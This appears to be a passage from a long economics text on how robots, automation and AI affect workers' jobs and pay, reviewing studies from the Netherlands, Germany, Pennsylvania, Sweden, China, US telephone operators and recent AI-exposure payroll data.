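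Firms without robots lost work to firms that had them, which supports the employers' claim that automation keeps plants open. But buying robots can protect a firm's own jobs even if the industry as a whole would have had more jobs without them.

Successful firms buy more machines. A factory with a rush of orders may hire people and install a robot in the same year, and the robot then appears to have created the jobs. In *Firm-Level Automation*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues found that Dutch firms that automated grew faster than those that did not, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Bonfiglioli and colleagues used methods that separate the effect of robots from the growth that leads firms to buy them, and found that employment fell at French firms that bought robots.

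The most hopeful evidence comes from Finland, where Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri studied a programme that subsidised manufacturers' purchases of advanced equipment. They compared firms that received the money with similar applicants that did not. The subsidised firms hired more people, and the mix of skills in their workforces stayed the same. The firms mainly used the machines to make new products instead of making the old ones with fewer people.

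Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Finnish study covers many kinds of equipment, only some of which replace workers. A machine that cuts a shape no one could cut before does not take over anyone's task. The comparison also leaves out firms that did not apply for subsidies, some of which may have lost sales to subsidised firms. The study shows that firms can invest heavily in machines without replacing people, but it is weak evidence about robots that do work people were already doing.

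Firm size seems to affect whether automation adds or cuts jobs, though the evidence is thin. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, tracked Portuguese firms before and after large imports of automated machinery and found that small firms added jobs while larger ones cut them. Low-educated manual workers in routine jobs gained relative to highly skilled staff, the opposite of the usual finding.

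### Pay and days worked at Dutch firms

A firm can replace half its staff and still report the same number of jobs, so firm-level job counts don't measure what happened to the people who worked there before it automated. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, followed individual workers in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2016. The study covered almost every private industry outside finance and a wide range of technology, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service.

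Dutch firms report what they pay outside specialists for automation, and the spending tends to come in bursts. Bessen and colleagues counted a firm as having an automation event in any year when automation's share of its costs was at least three times its usual level. Of 35,567 firms, 29 per cent had at least one such event. The researchers then looked at workers who had been with the firm for at least three years before the event.

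Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that automated with workers at firms that automated at least five years later, matching the two groups by industry, year and earlier pay. Workers at firms that never automated would have been a misleading comparison because firms that automate grow about 2 percentage points a year faster, whereas workers at firms that had not automated yet had similar prospects. The comparison relies on the assumption that the exact year in which a firm automates is unrelated to anything else that is about to change its workers' pay. Leaving out firms that had merged, split or restructured made little difference to the results. Leaving out firms that had probably changed managers made the losses somewhat smaller, which suggests that new managers caused some of the loss.

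Over five years, the average long-serving worker lost 9 per cent of one year's earnings. A 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues estimated the total at 10 per cent, or about €4,000, with the annual loss growing from 1 per cent in the year of automation to 3 per cent in the fifth year. The loss was still growing when the study period ended, so the total over a working life could be larger. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 per cent of the loss.

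Bessen and colleagues attribute the lost earnings mainly to days without work. Workers at automating firms left at a rate of 12.5 per cent in the fifth year, compared with 8.8 per cent in the comparison group, and spent about 13 more days without a job over the five years. But 13 days is less than 4 per cent of a year. Time without work can explain the whole loss only if the people out of work were unusually well paid, so a small fall in daily pay probably explains some of it. The researchers found no strong evidence of such a fall, but their data do not include hours, so they cannot tell a cut in hourly pay from a shorter working day.

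Older workers and people at small firms lost more. By the fifth year, long-serving workers at automating firms were 0.3 percentage points more likely to have retired early, compared with the 1.7 per cent who would have done so anyway. Recent hires lost nothing on average. They may have found it easier to learn new tasks, or the firm may have hired them with the machines in mind.

Similar bursts of spending on computers did not reduce workers' earnings. A clerk with a new computer may do the same job faster, while a self-service checkout does the cashier's job.

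After firms automated, workers left a few at a time, and Bessen and colleagues found no lasting fall in daily pay on average. By contrast, people who go through a mass layoff, which economists usually define as a firm losing at least 30 per cent of its staff at once, often earn less for years after finding new work, in the Netherlands as elsewhere.

The difference may be smaller than it looks, because mass-layoff studies follow people who lost their jobs, while the Dutch average also includes everyone who stayed. If one worker in ten left because of the automation and the whole loss fell on those workers, each would have lost 90 per cent of a year's pay. The Dutch figures do not show how the loss was shared, and measuring the later earnings of displaced workers requires studies that follow them separately.

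The method also leaves out workers laid off by the automating firm's rivals, applicants nobody hired, and firms that automate steadily without a burst of spending. Bessen and colleagues did not know what job each worker did, so they could not separate the people whose tasks the machines took over from the people who gained from the machines.

### Staying beside the machines

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen linked Dutch payroll records to surveys that asked people about their occupation. This let them separate industrial workers whose tasks robots could do, such as manual workers in routine jobs, from other industrial workers. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay fell by about 5 per cent for the first group and rose by about 3 per cent for the second.

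Those figures compare groups whose members change. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same people over time, the gain shrank to about 1.5 per cent and the loss to about 1 per cent, and that loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The firms that adopted robots had already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. But within the same firm and year, the directly affected workers still lost about 2.3 per cent relative to their colleagues. Workers who keep working alongside the robots typically seem to lose a little pay relative to colleagues who do other work.

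The firms that adopted robots used 4.3 per cent more hours in total, but their existing workers, followed over time, worked about 2 per cent fewer. New hires did the additional work. Growth at an automating firm therefore does not protect its existing staff's hours, and the fall in those hours is consistent with what Hyundai's union feared about overtime.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that adopting robots had only small effects on whether people kept their jobs, perhaps because Dutch law makes dismissal difficult. They counted a firm as a robot adopter if it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, which gave them only 218 adopters among almost 47,000 firms. A firm that bought its robots from a Dutch dealer would appear to have none.

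Dauth and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the additional retention among German workers came from people who moved to a different occupation in the same plant. The new occupations involved less routine work and more analysis and planning, and they tended to pay better. Workers do not appear to have returned to university to qualify, so they must have learned mostly on the job or in shorter courses.

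Factories also added robots slowly. The average German district added fewer than five per 1,000 workers in twenty years, which gave plants time to move people between jobs. Dauth and colleagues say that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, but comparing districts cannot separate the effect of the slow pace from the effects of works councils and strong exports.

Robots hardly changed the average earnings of German factory workers, but those who stayed at their plants gained while those who had to leave lost heavily. Part of this gap may exist because plants kept their most adaptable workers. Dauth and colleagues found that robots had not changed how the two groups differed in their recorded characteristics, but such records do not measure adaptability. The gap opened mainly between workers who had looked similar before the robots came, and those who had to leave did not easily recover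 their earnings.

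## Where displaced workers went and what they earned

The German factory workers who had to leave their plants did worse than those who stayed, but we can learn little from district figures about what happens to individuals after they lose a job. Economists who follow displaced workers ask whether they found work, how long it took and what it paid. Workers can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a welder who finds a job within a month at two-thirds of the old wage raises the re-employment rate but lowers average pay.

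### Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used quarterly earnings that Pennsylvania employers reported to the state from 1974 to 1986. They compared 9,568 people who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All of them had been with their firms since at least 1974, and most of the leavers were in their thirties or forties. To set aside people who quit or performed badly, the economists concentrated on mass layoffs, at firms that had shrunk by more than 30 per cent from their late-1970s peak.

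Six years after a mass layoff, the displaced workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than they would have if they had kept their jobs, a loss equal to 25 per cent of their earlier pay. The gap stopped closing after the third year, and it remained when the economists allowed for the possibility that firms had laid off people whose pay was already growing more slowly.

Displaced workers' earnings began to fall below the expected level about three years before they lost their jobs. In the last quarter before separation, they earned about $1,000 less than expected, and temporary layoffs had become more common. The earnings of colleagues who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms also fell behind those of workers elsewhere by roughly $300 a quarter. Estimates that start on the day of the layoff leave out both losses.

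Displaced factory workers who found another job in manufacturing earned 18 to 20 per cent less than expected, whether or not they stayed in the same narrow industry. Those who left manufacturing earned 38 per cent less. The local economy also mattered, since workers displaced around Pittsburgh lost about $700 a quarter more than those around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues (1993) estimate that if all of Pennsylvania had been as prosperous as Philadelphia, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller. Age and sex made little difference to the size of the loss.

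The 25 per cent figure for pay leaves out most long-term joblessness, because the economists included only people who had some earnings in every calendar year. About a fifth of long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in Pennsylvania again. Some had retired, moved away or started a business, and others had not found work.

These firms were also in trouble during a deep recession, whereas firms that automate often grow. People who left Pennsylvania firms that were not shrinking fast lost only about half as much at first and recovered within three to five years, though many of them had probably quit by choice. The 25 per cent loss is therefore probably too high an estimate for workers who leave a growing factory after it buys robots, but it may be about right for those at a rival that the robots helped put out of business.

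### Why the next job pays less

Part of the earnings loss could come from losing a premium that the old employer paid to everyone. A worker who moves from a generous company to an ordinary one loses that premium whatever his skills. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, tested this with Washington State records that include hours as well as pay. Workers displaced in the Great Recession earned less mainly because their hourly wage dropped at displacement and recovered slowly. Lost employer premiums explained only 17 per cent of the loss.

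This bears on the argument that automation wastes good jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the pay that laid-off workers lose as one measure of rent, and the Washington finding suggests that little of that loss came from leaving employers who paid all their staff well. The rest could still be rent, if a firm paid more to people it had come to know and trust, or it could be the value of skills that other firms do not use. Displaced workers are poorer either way, but retraining can help only with lost skills.

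Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the requirements in almost all online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed. They found that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after a job loss. In their account, employers keep creating jobs in the old occupation but ask for new skills, and workers who lack those skills move to lower-paying occupations that still use their existing ones. They report that the result came mainly from workers who switched out of the occupations most exposed to technological change.

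Suppose an accounts clerk on $40,000 loses her job when her employer closes. Other firms still hire accounts clerks, but they want people who can manage the software that now does the bookkeeping, so she becomes a receptionist on $30,000. If 45 per cent applied to her case, technology would account for $4,500 of the $10,000 she lost, even though it had nothing to do with the closure. The 45 per cent is a share of the earnings loss, not of layoffs. It covers any new skill requirement, including those from tools that make workers more productive.

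This mechanism makes it less likely that a displaced worker can do the same job elsewhere. The remaining tasks may be plentiful and well paid, as they were for the accounting clerks Autor and Thompson studied, but a worker whose experience was in the automated tasks may still be unable to do them.

### American workers displaced between 2023 and 2025

The US government surveys displaced workers every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who lost a job between January 2023 and December 2025 because a workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. About 3.3 million of them had held the job for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey.

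In January 2026, 66 per cent of these long-serving workers had a job, 18 per cent were looking for one and 16 per cent had left the labour force. The share with a job was 73 per cent among people aged 25 to 54 and 57 per cent among those aged 55 to 64.

Manufacturing accounted for 642,000 of the job losses. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by industry and class of worker of lost job* (2026), 69 per cent of the former factory workers had a job, slightly more than average, and 18 per cent had left the labour force. The share with a job had been 57 per cent two years earlier, according to the Bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2024), but the sample is small enough that the rise could be due to chance.

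Among displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another, 62 per cent earned at least as much as before in the January 2024 survey, compared with about 49 per cent in January 2026. The table shows the 2026 distribution, calculated from counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* (2026).

| New full-time pay compared with the lost job | All industries | Manufacturing |
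|---|---|---|
| Lower by 20 per cent or more | 27% | 33% |
| Lower by less than 20 per cent | 24% | 24% |
| The same, or higher by less than 20 per cent | 26% | 26% |
| Higher by 20 per cent or more | 23% | 17% |

The table leaves out people with no job, a part-time job or their own business, and including them makes the manufacturing figures look worse. Of every 100 factory workers who lost a long-held job, about 31 had no work in January 2026, another 31 had a full-time job that paid less, and 10 worked part time or for themselves. About 24 had a full-time job that paid at least as much as the old one. The remaining few did not report their pay.

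Even this comparison understates the loss, because it compares new pay with the last pay in the old job. Pay in a failing firm has often fallen already, and the worker would normally have had raises since then if the job had lasted. Jacobson and colleagues found that if they had known only the last year's earnings, their estimate of the loss would have been nearly half as large.

The re-employment rate also doesn't show how quickly people found work, because someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another before the interview, while someone who lost one in December 2025 had a month. Figures for all unemployed Americans, not only those who were displaced, suggest that searches have lengthened. In February 2026, 1.9 million people, a quarter of the unemployed, had been jobless for at least 27 weeks, up from 1.5 million a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor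 Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026).

About 45 per cent of the long-serving displaced workers had received written notice. Their re-employment rates were not statistically different from those of workers who hadn't, and the same was true in the 2024 survey. These results are weak evidence about longer intervals, because a notice may give only weeks and the employers who give it may be cutting more jobs at once, but they don't support the idea that even a short warning helps people find work.

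The survey has no question about automation. Among long-serving displaced workers, 44 per cent lost their jobs because their employer abolished their position or shift, up from about 38 per cent in the previous survey. Automation could be behind some of those cases, as could mergers or cost-cutting.

### Swedish workers in shrinking occupations

Losses look much smaller in a study of everyone in an occupation, including people who kept their jobs. Edin, Evans and colleagues (*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, 2022) followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. They used occupational employment forecasts to identify declines that workers could not have expected, and compared people in those occupations with similar people in others, controlling for measures of cognitive and other skills. Occupational decline reduced average earnings over the whole period by no more than 2 to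 5 per cent.

Over 28 years, the loss amounts to between seven and seventeen months' pay. Workers earned less while employed, worked for fewer years, and spent more time unemployed and in retraining. Edin and colleagues also found considerably larger losses among people who had started out among the lowest paid in their occupation.

The Swedish result is compatible with the Pennsylvanian one. If one worker in ten lost a quarter of her earnings for good and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 2.5 per cent, which is within the Swedish range. An occupation can also shrink over decades as people retire and employers do not replace them, whereas a mass layoff ends many jobs at once. The two studies also differ in country, period and method, so the gap between 25 per cent and 2 to 5 per cent does not measure the benefit of a slower decline. The Swedish result does show that an occupation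 can decline unexpectedly without ruining most of the people in it.

### Chinese workers and longer hours

China added robots much faster than Europe or the United States. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (*How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, 2024) followed 7,098 people aged 16 to 59 who worked for wages outside farming in 2010, using surveys up to 2016. They applied to Chinese cities the method Acemoglu and Restrepo had used to study the United States.

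Where exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, a person's chance of having a job fell by 5.4 percentage points. Most of the people affected were looking for work, and the rise in those who had stopped looking was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who still had jobs, hourly pay fell and monthly hours rose by about 8 per cent each, so annual earnings barely changed. For example, someone who had earned 20 yuan an hour for 220 hours a month would now earn about 18.5 yuan an hour for 238 hours, and still make about 4,400 yuan a month.

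Annual earnings alone would not show the harm robots did to people who stayed in work, because their hourly pay fell but their hours rose. Giuntella and colleagues think that people worked the extra hours to make up for lower hourly pay and a greater risk of unemployment. The size of these changes is less certain than their direction. People reported their own pay and hours, and when the economists compared 2010 directly with 2014, the fall in hourly pay was about 3 per cent and the rise in hours about 5 per cent.

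How people fared depended on their age and schooling. Employment fell by 7.2 points among people with a middle-school education or less, with no clear effect on those with at least three years of college. It fell by 3.7 points among people aged 16 to 24 and by 6.9 points among those aged 45 to 59. In the younger group, the share who had taken technical training in the past year rose by 4.2 points, from a base of about 3 per cent. The older group lost more jobs but trained no more than before, and more of them retired early. The robots had no measurable effect on whether people moved to another city.

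### Towns that recovered without their factory workers

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used American census and payroll records from 2000 to 2019 to show that a place can recover from job losses even when the people who lost those jobs do not. The losses came from import competition from China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, not from automation. The study compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, by how exposed their industries were to Chinese imports.

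Compared with less exposed zones, a zone with 100,000 working-age residents in 2000 and one standard deviation more exposure had about 840 fewer manufacturing jobs by 2010 and 1,380 fewer by 2019. It had only about 520 more jobs outside manufacturing by 2010, too few to offset the loss, but about 3,490 more by 2019, for a net gain of about 2,100 jobs. Most of the gain came after 2014.

The new jobs went mainly to young adults who had been below working age in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. These jobs were mostly in services such as shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, and all the net growth was in industries that pay relatively low wage premiums. The share of working-age people with a job was still about a percentage point lower in the exposed zones in 2019, although that estimate is imprecise. These zones could have more jobs and still have a lower employment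 rate because they also kept or attracted more people.

Autor and colleagues followed people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. For every 1,000 of them still of working age in 2019, one standard deviation more exposure meant 12 fewer working in local manufacturing, 16 fewer working in another zone, and 25 more working in local jobs outside manufacturing. These workers became less likely to move away, although moving is the expected response to a local slump. Those who switched to local services account for only about a tenth of the growth in service jobs.

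The original workers' employment rate was about one percentage point lower in 2010 and had mostly caught up by 2019, but their pay had not. Workers who had started in the lowest-paid third became less likely to work and less likely to reach the top third. Those in the middle third became more likely to fall to the bottom and less likely to rise to the top, even if they stayed in manufacturing. People from industries with high wage premiums had regained their employment rate by 2019, but more of them worked in industries with low premiums. Most of the original workers stayed in the labour market, but on average they did not fully recover their earnings. Autor and colleagues describe them as having aged in place.

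Some of this should carry over to automation. A 50-year-old assembler without a degree has the same house, family and skills whether the work went to China or to a robot, so he or she is likely to look for the same jobs nearby. A town's job count would mislead in the same way, because a newcomer's job in a clinic offsets an assembler's lost job. Displaced workers may also not recover with time alone. The rapid growth in import competition ended after 2007, but the original workers' pay had still not recovered more than a decade later.

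The size of the effect of imports can't be applied to automation. Imports replaced the output of whole plants and closed many of them, while an automated plant usually stays open and may move some of its workers to other jobs, as German plants did. Imports also did not make the exposed plants more productive, so no productivity gain increased demand for the remaining workers. The damage from imports was concentrated in a limited number of places. Software that offices everywhere adopt within a few years might do less harm to any one town, but it would leave fewer unaffected places for people to move to.

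### Crowding into the jobs that are left

When displaced workers compete for jobs that have not been automated, they can lower pay in those jobs. Some of the people already doing those jobs then look for work elsewhere and lower pay there too. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects.

Suppose a town has 1,000 shop workers earning $20 an hour, and a factory replaces 50 assemblers earning $28 an hour with robots. All 50 take shop jobs. If the shops' total wage bill stays at $20,000 an hour, it is now split among 1,050 people, who each earn about $19.05. The assemblers lose about $450 an hour in total. The original shop workers, who would not be counted as displaced, lose only about 95 cents an hour each but about $950 in total, roughly twice the assemblers' loss.

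If the same 50 assemblers spread out among 10,000 shop workers, each shop worker would lose about 10 cents an hour, and the total loss would still be about $1,000 an hour. Easier movement between jobs reduces each person's loss from crowding but does little to reduce the total.

How far pay falls in this example depends on how many more people shops will hire at lower pay. If shops hired more readily, pay would fall less. If cheaper goods from the factory left customers with more to spend and the shops' wage budget rose by 5 per cent, pay would stay at $20. This is the productivity effect. The $950 that shop workers lose goes to shop owners or, through lower prices, to customers, some of whom are workers themselves.

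Workers can therefore be harmed even when displaced people find new jobs. If the 50 assemblers had stayed unemployed, the shop workers would have kept their $20. A high re-employment rate can come with more crowding, especially if the jobs open to displaced people are few and need little training. The Chinese evidence is consistent with this, since hourly pay fell among people who still had jobs in the more exposed cities, mainly those with less education. But the survey cannot separate crowding from pay cuts for people who worked beside the robots.

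*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay among groups that specialised in routine tasks in fast-automating industries. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that when a group loses 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its pay falls by about 12 per cent relative to other groups.

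Neither number measures crowding by itself, because both compare one group with another and crowding narrows the gap between them. In the town above, shop workers become poorer, which brings them closer to the displaced assemblers, so a comparison between the two groups would understate the effect of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore built a second calculation that traces how tasks move between groups and how each move affects pay. They conclude that large changes in wage inequality can go together with modest productivity gains, which means there was little extra demand to offset the crowding.

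Crowding may not last, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* investment responds to the new technology over time, and the productivity effect outweighs the losses in the long run. The model has no estimate of how many years that takes. The Pennsylvanian workers' earnings were still 25 per cent behind after six years, and a person who loses a job at 58 may retire before the gains outweigh the losses.

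## Workers who were never hired

Records of displaced workers miss the people a firm never hires. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace workers who quit or retire, which is called attrition. Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks and normally hires 15 a year to replace those who leave. If new software means it needs only 90, it can hire 5 that year and dismiss nobody. Employment falls by a tenth, but hiring falls by two-thirds, and job seekers bear the whole loss.

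Layoff figures don't include those ten missing jobs. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI and the Job Market* that a position that never opens will not show up in unemployment claims either. The ten people who would have been hired cannot know it, and most of them probably find other work. To measure their loss, economists have to compare the jobs that entrants got with the ones they would otherwise have had. Employers rarely estimate how many hires they will avoid, but Amazon has forecast 600,000.

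Attrition shrinks a workforce quickly only where many people leave. Under a complete hiring freeze, a workforce that loses 40 per cent of its people each year shrinks by 80 per cent in a little over three years, while one that loses 5 per cent a year takes more than thirty. Attrition also depends on other employers, because people usually quit when they have somewhere to go. If many firms stop hiring at once, fewer workers leave, and a firm that wants to shrink has to hire even fewer people or start dismissing workers.

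### American telephone operators

Attrition does not always spare existing staff, even when turnover is very high. In the early twentieth century, operators connected telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all of them were young white women, and AT&T, which ran most of the American network, recorded turnover of up to 40 per cent a year. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate that about 14 per cent of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point, though only about 4 per cent of young white American-born women with jobs were operators in 1920. Because women passed through the job so quickly, closing it off affected several times as many of them as held it at any one time.

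Mechanical switching let callers dial the number themselves. AT&T's engineers recommended it in 1917 for the largest cities, where switchboards had become unwieldy and operators expensive. About a third of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and about 60 per cent by 1940, and the last exchanges changed over in 1978. The country had almost sixty years to adjust, but in most towns the changeover itself took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparing the exchange. Local newspapers reported the date.

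At 40 per cent annual turnover, a hiring freeze during those two or three years would have removed between 64 and 78 per cent of a city's operators without dismissals. AT&T expected the machines to replace up to 80 per cent of operators in large cities, so attrition could have made most of the cuts. But every call needed an operator until the machines took over, and a company that stopped hiring early would have had too few. Attrition works better when machines are introduced gradually, like the robots Amazon adds to a warehouse, than when they are introduced all at once.

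To find out what happened to the women, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers followed them using family trees that genealogists had compiled. They then compared operators in towns that had switched to dialling with those in towns that had not, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

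Ten years later, women whose town had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs were in occupations where typical pay was about 5 per cent lower than for former operators elsewhere. Few found other work in the telephone industry, where the new technicians' jobs went to men. These averages are fairly small because many women of the time stopped paid work within ten years anyway, and the loss was larger for women who wanted a career.

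Young women who came later did better. After a town switched, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but the shares of young women who had jobs, were married or were in school did not change. The table shows how employed young women's work changed.

| Change in share of working women (percentage points) | Aged 16 to 20 | Aged 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | –1.9 | –1.2 |
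| Restaurant workers | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The older group mostly replaced operating with office work that paid about the same. The younger group more often went into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

Women who would have become operators may have lowered other women's pay by crowding into other jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that pay fell in those jobs, but their data could have missed a change of as much as 10 per cent. If the lost operating jobs were 2 per cent of young women's work, and the total wages paid in the other jobs had stayed the same, pay would have dropped by only about 2 per cent.

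Employment probably held up after the switch to dialling because other employers found new uses for young women's work. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before in the towns that switched. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain this, since AT&T usually raised its rates after a switch. Dialling was also so-so automation, saving a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The new hiring depended on employers wanting to expand, and in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell after the switch.

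Most of this does not show up in national totals. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. It had more operators after two decades of automation than before because the network had grown. But the share who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69 to 28 per cent. Long-distance and emergency calls still needed a person, and AT&T preferred experienced operators for them.

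### Young Germans and factory work

In Germany, by contrast, existing staff mostly stayed employed when plants introduced robots, and factory jobs fell mainly because plants hired fewer young people. This is probably because German plants added robots gradually and could move people to other work, whereas a small-town telephone exchange lost most of its work in one day.

The two cases are more alike for entrants, since in both, young people found work elsewhere. The Germans who would have gone into factories started in services instead. Dauth and colleagues also found that in areas with more robots, young people moved away from vocational training and towards universities, and took more analytical, less routine jobs. They think the long-term effect on young workers is unclear and could be positive. If so, the share of job losses that falls on entrants is a poor measure of how much they suffer.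 An 18-year-old who goes to university because the local plant has stopped hiring may end up better off, but one who would have been a good toolmaker and takes a warehouse job instead may not.

### Young workers and AI

Experienced workers have also kept their jobs so far in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They rank occupations by Eloundou exposure scores and divide them into five groups.

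Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The 16 per cent in the 2025 version isn't directly comparable, because it adjusts for changes at individual firms. Calculated in the same way as the 19 per cent, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, and it grew by about four points in the next eleven months.

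Overall employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Employment grew in every older age group, and total employment rose by 6 per cent. The youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large fall in its exposed jobs hardly changes the total.

For young people, the gap between exposed and other jobs opened in hiring, and firms are not dismissing more of them. The rate at which young people leave exposed jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in other jobs. Lorica describes similar findings from the Bank of Canada, that exposed and unexposed work differ in how often people find jobs, not in how often they lose them. The New York Fed found that firms adopting AI were much more likely to retrain staff than to lay them off.

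This pattern would also appear if AI had no effect. Many firms hired heavily during the pandemic recovery, when interest rates were low, and rates rose just before ChatGPT's release. A firm that had hired too many people would stop recruiting before it dismissed anyone, so young applicants would lose out first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues and by Iscenko and Curto Millet in which exposed and unexposed occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT.

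Interest rates and over-hiring explain less than they might seem to. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at about 18 percentage points. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Exposed occupations shifted relative to others during the pandemic but were roughly back at their pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent, which would be unexpected if firms were cutting surplus staff.

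Education is a more serious problem. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the 18-point gap to about 9 points, which could be due to chance. The market for graduates may be weak for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against the first explanation but does not rule it out.

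The gap is also smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Other studies, by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. Employment could still have fallen among young workers, who are too few to move the average.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Some users of Claude hand over a whole task, and others work through it with the model. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10 per cent more for each standard deviation that an occupation's use leaned towards handing over whole tasks, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher than expected. Interest rates would not produce that difference. These are correlations,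 and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably caused some of it, but given the education result, its share could be most of the gap or much less than half.

### Losing the work that gives experience

If firms stop hiring beginners, they may eventually run short of experienced people. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) presents a model in which automating junior work can make the whole economy poorer in the long run. This is relevant to automating the easiest work first because firms often give the easiest tasks to beginners.

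People in the model work for two periods. They can enter a career in which they do junior tasks when young and senior tasks when older, or take a job that needs no experience and pays the same in both periods. Nobody can do senior tasks without having been a junior. Firms need both kinds of task done, and machines can do only the junior ones.

Suppose a junior earns $30,000 a year, a senior earns $60,000, and the job without a career pays $40,000 throughout. Suppose people also value a dollar in the second half of their working life at 50 cents today, which corresponds to interest of about 3.5 per cent a year over twenty years. The career is then worth $30,000 plus half of $60,000, and the other job is worth $40,000 plus half of $40,000. Both come to $60,000, so someone with these options would have no preference.

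Now a machine does junior work for 10 per cent less. Juniors compete with it, so their pay falls to $27,000. Seniors become more productive because junior work is cheaper, and in the model their pay rises to about $63,250. Total pay over the two periods rises slightly, from $90,000 to $90,250. But the career is now worth only about $58,600 to a young person, because the pay cut comes first and the raise comes later. The undecided person therefore takes the other job and produces $80,000 over the two periods ($40,000 in each) instead of $90,000.

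Each person who stays in the career adds about $250 to output, and each who leaves it subtracts about $10,000. Output therefore falls if more than about 2 people in 100 leave. If the machine were 50 per cent cheaper, each person who stayed would add nearly $10,000, and about half would have to leave before output fell. This is why the result applies to so-so automation. In Restrepo's version of the task-based model, even so-so automation raises output, because nobody has to learn anything before doing a harder task. (My example holds the interest rate fixed, whereas in the full model it changes too.)

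The loss takes a generation to appear. When the machines arrive, the economy still has all the seniors who trained under the old system, so output rises at first and falls only when they retire. These seniors earn more and never had to accept lower pay as juniors. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would leave someone worse off, including those seniors.

Asriyan and colleagues applied the model to American robots, which they estimate could do 21 per cent of junior tasks and 6 per cent of senior ones. In the model, if robots cut the cost of those tasks by a realistic 30 per cent, output rises by about 2.6 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent if nobody had been put off a career. They assume that young people discount later pay at 10 per cent a year, about the interest rate on a personal loan. The effect would be smaller at a lower rate, and would vanish if people valued early and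 late pay equally. In the calculation, robots also push 4.5 per cent of people out of the labour force, nearly the whole rise since 1980 in the share of American men outside it. That would leave almost none of the rise to other causes, although they accept that there were some.

They also found that industries where robots mainly suited younger workers' tasks lost more jobs after 1980, while their workforces grew older and pay rose more steeply with experience. A one-standard-deviation increase in this bias towards younger workers' tasks was associated with about 10 per cent lower employment. The direction of these results fits the model, but industries declining for other reasons also tend to have ageing workforces.

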